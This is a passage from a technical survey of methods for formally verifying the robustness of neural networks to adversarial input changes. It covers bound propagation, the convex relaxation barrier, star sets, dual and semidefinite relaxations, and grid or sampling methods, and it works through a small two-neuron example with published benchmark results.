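The bound is q ≥ −1 with a = 0 or a = 1, and q ≥ 0 with a = 1/2. The latter is exact, since q is 0 at the centre of the square. CROWN and DeepPoly would both return −1 here, while DeepZ, whose slope is 1/2 on this range, would return 0 despite its lower ranking.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) turned the slopes into variables, an approach now known as alpha-CROWN. The algorithm computes a bound, uses gradients to adjust the slopes and tighten the bound, and repeats. In the example above, starting from a = 1, it would lower a to 1/2. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound at every step and the user can stop at any time.

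A linear programming (LP) solver can use both lower constraints, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line, and the three form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Xu and colleagues explain that propagation with the best slopes gives exactly the LP's bound if both methods start from the same l and u for every hidden neuron. Propagation consists of matrix operations like those in training, so it runs well on a GPU, whereas LP solvers generally don't.

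Optimising the slopes can give a tighter bound than that LP, because alpha-CROWN can also tighten l and u, which shrinks the triangles that the LP treats as fixed. With looser bounds of −4 and 4 on z1 and z2, each upper line would be z/2 + 2 and the bound on h1 + h2 would be 5 instead of 3. Alpha-CROWN's successor, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), adds variables for neurons that a search has split into cases. In that paper's experiments, optimising the new variables helped more than optimising the slopes.

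### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes proves the running example robust on the full square. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the network has z1 = z2 = 1 and h1 = h2 = 1. The triangle for each ReLU also allows h = 1.5 at z = 1, so the relaxed problem contains a point with h1 + h2 = 3. Any method that uses only these triangles has to allow for that point.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit applies to a large class of methods. They considered every relaxation that replaces each activation function separately with convex constraints on its input and output. For a ReLU, the triangle is the tightest of these. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly all use looser versions of it, so none can give tighter bounds than an LP that uses the triangle for every neuron and the best hidden-layer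 bounds such LPs can provide. Solving the dual problem instead doesn't help, since its optimum is the same.

Existing methods might still have been far from the limit, so Salman and colleagues computed it. They solved linear programs to find the lowest and highest input of every hidden neuron, then solved another set for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

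The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is a bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most ε. MIPVerify produced the results in the MILP columns, with a time limit of one hour per problem.

| Training | ε | At least (MILP) | At most (MILP) | At most (best triangle LP) | At most (fast dual method) |
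|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of a barrier. The true error is below 6%, but even the best relaxation of this type can't show it is below 10%. Moving from the fast method to the optimal one closes less than half of the gap. In the second and third rows, MILP often ran out of time, so the true error is uncertain, but it is far below the LP's figure.

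Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest change a gradient-based attack needed to succeed. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. For CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The attack may have missed closer adversarial examples, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap. The test used only ten images from each dataset.

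The network in the last row of the table was trained to minimise a bound from the fast dual method, and the LP then came within three percentage points of the exact answer. Despite the barrier, a loose relaxation may be good enough for someone who can choose how to train the network. The barrier is a more serious obstacle for someone who has to verify a network as it is.

The barrier limits methods that relax one neuron at a time only if they treat a ReLU as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also relaxes one neuron at a time, but gets past the barrier by using the separate inputs that make up z. In the running example, x1 ≤ 1, so z1 = x1 + x2 can't exceed 1 + x2. Since 1 + x2 is never negative, h1 ≤ 1 + x2. By the same argument, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the network robust. The tightest relaxation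 of this kind may need exponentially many constraints, as Li and colleagues note, so a practical method has to select the useful ones. Methods can also get past the barrier by splitting neurons into cases or relating several neurons to each other.

### Exact propagation with star sets

Propagation can also be exact if the method can keep several shapes instead of one. NNV and nnenum do this with star sets. A star set has a centre, a list of direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far a point may move in each direction. To pass a star set through a weighted sum, the tool transforms the centre and the directions and leaves the constraints unchanged. This step is exact and takes little computation.

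An unstable ReLU splits the set in two. In one part z ≥ 0 and the value passes through unchanged. In the other z ≤ 0 and the value becomes zero. The square in the running example turns into a diamond of pairs (z1, z2), with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Splitting it at z1 = 0 and then at z2 = 0 gives four pieces:

- Where both inputs are positive, the piece is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).
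- Where only z1 is positive, the piece flattens onto the line from (0, 0) to (2, 0).
- Where only z2 is positive, it flattens onto the line from (0, 0) to (0, 2).
- Where both are negative, it collapses to the point (0, 0).

The largest value of h1 + h2 in any piece is 2, so the network is robust on the square. The pieces are the geometric form of the four cases in the original sign table.

The number of pieces can double at every unstable neuron, but it often grows far more slowly because the tool discards empty pieces and a neuron that is unstable on the whole region may be stable on a particular piece. Exact propagation therefore remains practical when the network has few inputs or when few neurons are unstable, usually because the region is small.

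Exact star sets suit the ACAS Xu aircraft networks well, because each network has only five inputs. Urban and Miné report that they were on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on these networks, and over 70 times faster than an earlier version that stored each piece as an ordinary polyhedron. The improved implementation in nnenum verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in less than ten minutes on a laptop. Star sets can also handle much larger networks if the input region is very small. When a version adapted to images was tested on the large image classifiers VGG16 and VGG19, the size of the input region affected the running time more than the size of the network did.

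NNV can also avoid splitting by enclosing each unstable ReLU in the triangle and keeping a single star set. This method was about 118 times faster than Reluplex on the aircraft networks, but it is incomplete. In the running example, it would again give a bound of 3.

### Why the two categories overlap

Meng and colleagues describe layerwise propagation as a faithful simulation. Exact star sets fit that description, but most of the other methods they list as layerwise compute enclosures. The proof that an enclosure is sound is the same whether or not its inventors use the terms of abstract interpretation.

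Salman and colleagues group the methods by their actual bounds. They put Fast-Lin, Neurify and DeepZ together because all three use parallel lines, and CROWN with DeepPoly because both adapt the lower slope. Meng and colleagues split both groups, separating CROWN from DeepPoly, and DeepZ from Fast-Lin and Neurify. Urban and Miné divide the methods in a similar way to Meng and colleagues.

Users of these methods can often ignore the boundary between propagation and abstract interpretation. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepPoly inside a larger algorithm but notes that CROWN or DeepZ would also work, because the algorithm only needs linear functions of the input that bound each neuron. Albarghouthi drops the distinction in his textbook and covers boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra together as "abstraction-based" verification, which he contrasts with constraint-based verification.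 Exact propagation doesn't fit neatly into his abstraction-based category either, because he equates abstraction-based methods with approximate ones.

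## What do dual and semidefinite formulations add?

Meng and colleagues discuss seven works that bound the margin by mathematical optimisation, two based on linear or general duality and five on semidefinite programming. Linear duals mostly reproduce the bounds of the straight-line methods, but are fast enough to use in training. Semidefinite programs can prove properties that the straight-line methods can't, though they require much more computation.

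### Why a dual solver can stop early

Consider the running example on the L-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around (0, 0). Both z1 and z2 lie between −0.8 and 0.8, so the relaxation includes h1 ≤ z1/2 + 0.4, h2 ≤ z2/2 + 0.4 and h1 ≥ 0. Multiplying such inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them always gives another true inequality:

- Adding the two upper lines gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 0.8, which is at most 1.2.
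- Doubling the first upper line and subtracting h1 ≥ 0 gives h1 ≤ z1 + 0.8. Adding the second upper line gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.2, which is at most 2.0.

The multipliers are the variables of the dual problem, and solving it means finding the multipliers that give the best bound. Weak duality means that every permitted choice gives a valid bound, even if it is a poor one. The bound of 2.0 is far from the best, but it is below 2.5, so it proves the network robust on this ball. A dual optimiser can stop as soon as its bound is good enough, and if it runs out of time, its last bound is still sound.

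An unfinished search on the original (primal) relaxation gives no such guarantee. Halfway through, the solver might be at the point x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 0.2. This point shows only that the relaxed maximum is at least 0.4, which is below the true maximum of 0.8 on this ball, and a proof needs an upper bound.

### The linear dual as a backward pass

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, showed how to get a dual bound without an LP solver. Surveys call their method ConvDual. It starts from the triangle relaxation and evaluates the dual in one backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the pass that computes gradients during training. On the full square of the running example, the pass goes as follows:

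1. Raising h1 or h2 by 1 lowers the margin by 1, so each starts with the value 1.
2. At an unstable ReLU with input range l to u, the pass multiplies a positive value by u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here. An always-active ReLU would leave the value unchanged, and an always-inactive one would set it to 0.
3. Going back through the weights gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for x1 and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for x2.
4. The bound is the margin's constant, minus ε times the sum of the absolute input values, minus |l| times the scaled value at each unstable neuron. That is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5.

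The straight lines gave this same bound earlier. If a negative value reaches an unstable neuron, the pass multiplies it by α, the slope of the lower line. Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear.

Like the straight-line methods, ConvDual uses its own bounding procedure to find l and u for the hidden neurons. This takes a separate pass for each input and for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter said this part of their method scaled worst, and they considered it infeasible for ImageNet.

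### The same bound in three families

Salman and colleagues showed how ConvDual relates to the straight-line methods. They bounded each activation function with one upper and one lower line, derived the dual, and obtained a backward pass that reproduces ConvDual exactly. With Wong and Kolter's slope, the pass also reproduces Fast-Lin, and with CROWN's rule for the lower slope, it reproduces CROWN. DeepZ and DeepPoly, which they group with Fast-Lin and CROWN, give numerically the same bounds.

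| Method | Family according to Meng and colleagues | Slope of the lower line |
|---|---|---|
| ConvDual | SAT/LP encoding | u/(u − l) |
| Fast-Lin | Layerwise propagation | u/(u − l) |
| DeepZ | Abstract interpretation | u/(u − l) |
| CROWN | Layerwise propagation | 0 or 1 |
| DeepPoly | Abstract interpretation | 0 or 1 |

The bounds match only if the methods use the same l and u for the hidden neurons. CROWN and DeepPoly must also use the same slope when the range is symmetric. In the running example, all five methods return −0.5.

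The strategy labels are no more reliable here than the family labels. Meng and colleagues label ConvDual, but not Fast-Lin, as mathematical optimisation, although ConvDual computes its multipliers with a formula and runs no optimisation during verification. They also describe ConvDual as using a MILP encoding, but its relaxation has no integer variables.

The method that surveys call Duality, by Dvijotham and colleagues, computes bounds from the dual of the exact problem, with the ReLUs left as they are. Salman and colleagues proved that its best bound equals that of the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. The running example shows why. Attach a multiplier of 1/2 to each of the equations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The dual then maximises ReLU(z) − z/2 separately for each neuron, and each maximum is 1, at z = 2 or z = −2. The inputs contribute x1, which is at most 1,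 so the total is again 3. No other multipliers do better. Although the ReLUs are exact, the separate maximisations can use values of z1 and z2 that no single input produces.

### Training with the dual bound

Because ConvDual's bound is differentiable, developers can train a network to improve it. Wong and Kolter did this for a convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.1, which took about five hours on one GPU. The resulting network misclassified 1.80% of unmodified test images and 4.11% under a gradient-based attack, and the dual bound proved that no attack within ε could raise the error above 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network had a lower error on unmodified images, 1.07%, but the attack raised it to 81.68%, and the bound could not rule out an error of 100%.

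A deployed system can also use the bound to screen inputs. If it flags every input whose predicted class it can't certify, it will catch any adversarial example within ε of an input that the network classifies correctly. It will also flag some harmless inputs.

### Writing a ReLU with quadratic constraints

A tighter relaxation has to keep more of the dependence between neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of h = ReLU(z):

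h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0

The equation means that h is either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Input ranges can also be written as quadratic constraints. In the running example, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 exactly when x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1. The resulting quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP) is still exact and NP-hard.

The next step, called lifting, replaces products by new variables. Let v = (1, x1, x2, h1, h2), and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix of all products of two entries of v. Each quadratic constraint is now linear in the entries of P. For example, h1·(h1 − z1) = 0 becomes

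P[h1, h1] = P[h1, x1] + P[h1, x2]

A matrix P of products is also positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w, and has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Of all these conditions, only the rank condition is not convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program (SDP), which algorithms can solve in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy.

### Why the semidefinite bound is about 2.414

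Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. Without the rank condition, each quantity in the network therefore becomes a vector instead of a number. The constant 1 becomes a unit vector e, and the ordinary value of any other quantity is its dot product with e. We can then bound h1 + h2 in a few steps:

1. The equation h1·(h1 − z1) = 0 makes the vectors h1 and h1 − z1 perpendicular. So h1 lies on a sphere whose diameter is the vector z1.
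2. That sphere has centre z1/2 and radius |z1|/2. The ordinary value of h1 is therefore at most half the ordinary value of z1, plus |z1|/2.
3. The same holds for h2. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, the ordinary value of h1 + h2 is at most that of x1, plus (|z1| + |z2|)/2.
4. The vectors z1 and z2 are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides x1 and x2, so |z1|² + |z2|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|² ≤ 4. This limits |z1| + |z2| to 2√2.

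The semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The margin is therefore at least 0.086, which proves that the network is robust on the whole square. The linear bound of 3 could not prove this. For a ball of radius ε around (0, 0), the semidefinite bound is about 2.414·ε, so it proves robustness for ε up to about 1.035. The linear bound proves it up to 0.833, and an exact analysis up to 1.25. Raghunathan and colleagues use the same two neurons to illustrate the advantage of their relaxation.

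The bound is still above the true maximum of 2, because the relaxed problem reaches 2.414 when x1 equals e and x2 is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The ordinary value of x2 is then 0, while the matrix entry for x2² is 1. No real number has this property, and the rank condition would have excluded this solution.

Weak duality applies to semidefinite programs too. For any t > 0, |z| is at most |z|²/(2t) + t/2, so step 4 can be replaced by

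h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1/t + t/2

Here t acts as a multiplier. With t = 1 the bound is 2.5, slightly too high for a proof, and with t = 1.5 it is about 2.417, which is low enough. The best choice, t = √2, lowers the bound only to 2.414.

Semidefinite relaxations can be looser than linear ones. For a single ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to 3, the triangle relaxation allows an output of at most 1.5 when the input is 1, while the semidefinite relaxation allows 1.618. A verifier can avoid this loss by adding the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program as a constraint. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from treating neurons jointly, which is also why the convex barrier does not apply to it. For networks with random weights, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a gap between the two relaxations that grows with the square root of the dimension.

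### An exact solution of an inexact problem

The quadratic encoding (QCQP) is exact but not convex. For example, the pairs (z, h) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy h·(h − z) = 0, but their midpoint, (0, 1), does not. Interior-point methods, a standard class of solvers for convex problems, can solve the SDP, which is convex. However, the SDP is a relaxation, so a negative bound on the margin doesn't imply a counterexample. Meng and colleagues wrongly combine the properties of these two problems when they write that interior-point methods can solve the quadratic encoding with a guarantee of soundness and completeness.

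If the margin's constant in the running example is 2.2 instead of 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is robust. But the semidefinite bound is 2.2 − 2.414 = −0.214, so the verdict is "unknown" no matter how accurate the solver is.

The relaxation gives the exact answer when its solution has rank one, because all the vectors then lie along e and give real values for the inputs and neurons. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a condition of this kind that Zhang found for single-layer networks. It also gives assumptions under which its own relaxation is exact, and notes that an earlier semidefinite verifier, DeepSDP, is not always tight.

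### Cost and scale

According to Meng and colleagues, an interior-point solver can take time up to the order of n⁶ for a network with n hidden neurons. The matrix has on the order of n² unknown entries, and solving a general system of linear equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the number of hidden neurons can therefore multiply the running time by 64.

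Researchers have reduced this cost in several ways, and the published results before 2025 are now history:

- An early method by Raghunathan and colleagues, which surveys call Certify, handled only one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter cite its guaranteed error bound on MNIST as 35%, compared with their own 5.8% on a larger network.
- The 2018 relaxation covers any number of layers. It gave a useful guarantee at ε = 0.1 for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, without any training for verification. Tjeng and colleagues obtained one with integer programming at about the same time.
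- DeepSDP improved scalability, but only for networks with up to five layers, according to Meng and colleagues.
- LayerSDP uses smaller matrix constraints that follow the network's layers, and adds linear constraints to tighten them. Meng and colleagues consider this combination promising.

SDP-FO made the largest reported gain. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes it as a first-order method, meaning that it improves the dual multipliers by following gradients. It never has to store the full matrix. Each step uses a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, and memory grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. On networks trained without verification in mind, it raised verified accuracy under L-infinity changes from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. (Verified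 accuracy is the same quantity as certified accuracy.)

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that the running time of existing semidefinite verifiers grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. They consider these verifiers impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and hardware.

### Semidefinite verifiers in 2025 and 2026

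Interior-point solvers for full semidefinite programs generally need points that strictly satisfy every inequality, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) concerns the loss of such points. SDP-CROWN avoids a large solver by using a semidefinite argument inside bound propagation. It keeps the slopes of the linear bounds and tightens only the constant term, with a formula derived from a semidefinite dual. This adds one variable per layer, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

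SDP-CROWN is designed for L2 balls. Suppose the inputs of the running example lie in the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. Then (z1, z2) lies in a disc of radius √2. Ordinary propagation encloses that disc in a square, and its bound has to hold even at the corners, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2. SDP-CROWN's bound has to hold only on the disc, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1. This lowers the upper limit from 2.414 to 2, the exact maximum. In a layer of n neurons, the constant term can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

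Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on 200 images each. The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image for two of them, a small fully connected MNIST network with an L2 radius of 1 and a CIFAR-10 network of about 65,000 neurons with a radius of 8/255. The Lipschitz bound multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can amplify a change to its input. Its times are totals rather than per-image averages.

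| Method | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, from an attack | 54% | 72.5% |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% (0.3 hours) | Too slow |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Beta-CROWN | 36% (302 s) | 5% (289 s) |
| Alpha-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Best triangle LP | 9% (75 s) | Too slow |
| Lipschitz bound | 29% (0.02 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |

On the MNIST network, the full semidefinite program came within one percentage point of the upper limit, but it was too slow for the other eight networks. SDP-CROWN was well behind it on the MNIST network and slightly behind beta-CROWN, but had a clear advantage on the larger network. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to keep their Lipschitz bounds small, so the results may not hold for networks trained normally.

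None of the 13 tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the main competition in 2026 mentions a semidefinite method. The description of the winner, alpha,beta-CROWN, lists seven component methods but not SDP-CROWN, even though Huan Zhang advised the team and co-wrote the SDP-CROWN paper. The competition's robustness queries typically use boxes, where SDP-CROWN's correction for L2 balls offers no comparable benefit. alpha,beta-CROWN still uses linear duality, because the slopes it optimises by gradient ascent are the free α variables in Wong and Kolter's dual.

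## When can checking finitely many inputs prove robustness?

A verifier can also run the network on finitely many inputs and try to infer how it behaves on all the others. Meng and colleagues call this family of methods discretisation and place a single tool, DLV, in it. One violation among the checked inputs refutes robustness, but a proof requires additional knowledge about how the network behaves on the inputs between them.

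### How DLV searches

DLV starts from an image and searches a region around it. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes this search in terms of manipulations, which are small changes that should leave the class the same. In the tool, a manipulation moves some of the selected values up or down by a fixed amount. DLV applies manipulations one after another until the next one would leave the region. The search is exhaustive if it tries every sequence of manipulations and the boxes spanned by the manipulations cover the whole region.

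Even an exhaustive search proves robustness only if the steps are minimal, meaning that any change of class inside a step's box would also show at one of the step's two ends. Huang and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient but consider it intractable to check for a large network.

DLV partly makes up for this by repeating the search in deeper layers. The region in each layer must cover the region from the layer before, and a sequence of steps in the new layer must reproduce every step in the old one. If the deeper search finds no change of class, the shallower search would find none either. The solver Z3 chooses regions and step sizes that meet these conditions. Requiring exact reproduction made the steps too small to search in a reasonable time, so DLV accepts a sequence that passes close enough to its target. A violation found in a hidden layer also needs a check, because some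 combinations of hidden values don't correspond to any input.

A small experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why the step size matters. They trained a network with two inputs to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. They allowed each input to change by up to 1 around one point, and checked that point and eight neighbours. All nine had the same class, although the boundary between the classes ran through the region. A search in the first hidden layer did find a change of class, but it varied only two of that layer's 20 neurons and was not guaranteed to succeed.

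For image networks, DLV varies only the hidden values that lie furthest from their layer's average.

| Network | Values that DLV could change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Up to 150 of 21,632 in the first layer | A change of class for most images, within 100 changed values |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 in the first layer | Adversarial examples in seconds to 20 minutes |
| VGG16, for ImageNet | 20,000 of 3,211,264 in the second layer | One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes, and DLV reported another as safe |

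The "safe" verdict for the second street sign covers changes to only about 0.6% of the layer's values, and only in fixed steps. These experiments are better evidence that DLV can find adversarial examples than that it can prove robustness. On 500 MNIST images, DLV found an adversarial example for 52.3% when it could change 75 hidden values, and for 98% when it could change 450. Two attack algorithms reached 97.2% and 99% on the same images.

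### Covering a region with a grid

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that later work can guarantee minimal steps by using a Lipschitz constant. This is a number K that limits how fast a function f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the region

If every point of the region lies within distance r of some grid point, f can exceed its highest value on the grid by at most K·r. In the running example, f is h1 + h2. Changing each input by at most δ changes f by at most 2δ, so K = 2 in the L-infinity norm. The network is robust if the highest grid value plus 2r is below 2.5.

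| Points checked | Largest distance to a checked point | Highest value found | Upper bound on h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grid that includes the edges | 0.5 | 2 | 2 + 2·0.5 = 3 |
| 5 × 5 grid that includes the edges | 0.25 | 2 | 2 + 2·0.25 = 2.5 |
| 6 × 6 grid that includes the edges | 0.2 | 2 | 2 + 2·0.2 = 2.4 |
| Centres of 3 × 3 equal cells | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 + 2·0.333 = 2 |
| Centre of the square | 1 | 0 | 0 + 2·1 = 2 |

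The 3 × 3 grid with edge points fails, but the 6 × 6 grid, with a spacing of 0.4, succeeds. Edge points are wasteful here because h1 + h2 already reaches its maximum of 2 on the edge x1 = 1, yet the rule still adds an allowance for a further rise. Running the network once, at the centre, gives the exact bound.

That one run is enough only because the constant is exact, and finding the exact constant required the slopes of all four linear pieces, the same case analysis that had already proved robustness. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound takes less computation but gives K = 4, because the first layer and the final sum can each double a change. With K = 4, the run at the centre point proves only that h1 + h2 is at most 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic, and the smallest grid of cell centres that proves robustness has 25 points.

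Without a Lipschitz constant, checking only the nine cell centres can be badly misleading. In the fragile version of the network, with 1.95 in place of 2.5, the lowest margin at these points is 0.62, so checking them does not reveal the violations. The Lipschitz bound of 2 is above 1.95, so using it correctly yields no proof.

Other knowledge about a function can also bound its values between the checked inputs. In this example h1 + h2 is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. A convex function on a box has its maximum at a corner, so running the network at the four corners proves the bound of 2 without a Lipschitz constant. The convexity comes from the positive weights in the final sum. Networks with several layers and weights of both signs are generally not convex.

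The main obstacle is the number of points to check. Six points per input means 36 points for the two-input running example, 7,776 for an aircraft network with five inputs, and 6^784, or about 10^610, for a 784-pixel image. The L2 norm requires even more points, because the corners of a grid cell are further from its centre than under L-infinity. With 784 inputs, the largest distance to a grid point is 28 times as large under L2 as under L-infinity.

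### Choosing the points as the search proceeds

A regular grid checks safe areas as densely as doubtful ones. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, which uses earlier results to choose the next point to check. From each checked point, it draws lines that slope down at rate K on both sides. The function can't go below these lines, and the lowest place where two of them meet gives a lower bound.

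Take the line x2 = 0 in the running example, and suppose we know only that the margin changes at a rate of at most 3 along it. (The true limit is 2.)

1. The margin is 2.5 at x1 = −1 and 0.5 at x1 = 1. The lines from these two points meet at x1 = 1/3, at a height of −1.5, so there is no proof yet.
2. DeepGO runs the network at x1 = 1/3 and gets a margin of about 1.83.
3. The lines from the new point meet the old ones at a height of about 0.17 on both sides. The margin is therefore positive along the whole line, after three runs.

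With two inputs, each evaluation along x1 requires a complete search along x2, and every further input adds another nested search. The number of runs can therefore grow exponentially with the number of varying inputs. The number of neurons matters less, although a larger network takes longer to run and may have a larger constant.

The experiments reflect this. On six networks with two inputs and 100 to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 0.4 to 15.1 seconds. Sherlock's longest run took almost ten minutes, and Reluplex finished only the two smallest networks. Ruan and colleagues took the Sherlock and Reluplex times from another paper, which had used a more powerful computer. They also tested networks with up to 19 layers on digit images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, but let only eight pixels vary at a time. In one case, the network's confidence in the correct digit never fell below 74.36%, whatever the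 brightness of those eight pixels, so its classification could not change.

The method works for any layer with a known Lipschitz constant, which Ruan and colleagues show includes sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers.

DeepGO can also estimate K by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor above 1. The estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but it may be too small when the search stops. On the line above, the slope between the two endpoints is 1, so a factor of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.5, still below the true value of 2. A proof based on such an estimate is not sound. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same kind of estimate.

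### Searching for the nearest adversarial example as a game

Other work looks for the maximum safe radius, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of changes to the image by random sampling. Every adversarial example it finds gives an upper limit on the safe radius, but a proof of safety needs a lower limit.

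*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses a tool called DeepGame to compute both limits. One player chooses a feature (a group of pixels), and the other changes a pixel in that group by a fixed step. If both players try to reach an adversarial example with the smallest possible change to the image, the value of the game is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on a grid. If the first player instead tries to prevent one, the value measures how robust the image's most robust feature is.

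For the lower limit, DeepGame uses A* search, which always continues from the image with the lowest estimated total distance. The estimate is the distance already covered plus the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, which is the least further distance that could change the class. At the centre of the running example, the estimate is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which is the exact safe radius.

The radius computed from the grid is close to the true radius if the margin at every grid point is large enough to rule out a change of class within half a grid cell. This condition is hard to meet when the region contains adversarial examples, because grid points next to a class boundary have very small margins. The condition is more useful for proving that a smaller ball contains no adversarial examples.

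The gap between the two limits can be very large. For one MNIST image, DeepGame found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84 but proved safety only up to 0.012, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three brightness steps. Each round of the A* search took minutes at first and hours later on. The gap widened when Wu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds and let more features vary. They estimate that the full game tree for a small image has about 1000^20 nodes, or 10^60.

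### When the inputs really are finite

Huang and colleagues justify discretisation partly by noting that digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, which allows only 256 levels. The set of possible images is therefore finite, and checking all of them needs no Lipschitz constant. But this argument applies to pixels, not to the hidden values that DLV changes in most of its experiments.

A finite set can still be too large to check. An L-infinity ball with ε = 2/255 allows five levels for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10^2147 images. Limiting the number of changed pixels reduces the number of images more than limiting the size of each change. An MNIST image has 784 × 255 = 199,920 variants that differ from it in exactly one pixel. At 10,000 images per second, checking them all would take 20 seconds, and checking the roughly 20 billion variants with two changed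 pixels would take 23 days.

A network whose inputs are a few yes-or-no answers or categories is also a good candidate for checking every input. Twenty binary inputs have about a million combinations, while a hundred have about 10^30. For larger fully binarised networks, an exact Boolean encoding avoids listing the combinations one by one.

An exhaustive check is sound and complete for the listed inputs, whatever the network's architecture, and it can run the deployed network instead of a mathematical model. But if a camera system rescales its pictures before classification, for example, the network may receive values that were not on the list, and the check does not cover them. Urban and Miné make a similar caveat about model checking, whose guarantees hold for the finite model but not necessarily for the original system.

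Finite checking is therefore reasonable when only a few inputs vary and a valid Lipschitz constant is available, or when the inputs have few enough combinations to list. Preset ranges for a small controller can meet the first condition, as can a region where only a few pixels vary. One-pixel L0 specifications meet the second. A norm ball that lets every pixel of an image vary meets neither, although Meng and colleagues list DLV under the L1 and L2 norms.

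### Sampling can refute but not prove

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box. Ladner and colleagues report that it first checks a Sobol sequence, a set of points that fills a box more evenly than random points do. It then runs optimisation algorithms from the most promising points to find the lowest and highest outputs, and searches near those for violations. A counterexample found this way is as valid as one from any other tool.

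SobolBox also returns UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. But this range is an under-approximation, so the true range may be wider. With only the nine cell centres in the running example, the highest value of h1 + h2 would be 1.33, and the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that the fragile network is robust. Optimisation makes such a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. The tool's author, Sarthak Das, describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". For problems with binary inputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never returns UNSAT.

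In the competition, NNV also begins with a fixed number of simulations, but only to look for counterexamples. If it finds none, it analyses the whole region with star sets.

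## How are incomplete methods refined and combined?

When an incomplete method returns "unknown", iterative refinement repeats the analysis with smaller cases or extra constraints. The most common form, branch and bound, can turn a fast incomplete method into a complete one.

### Branch and bound

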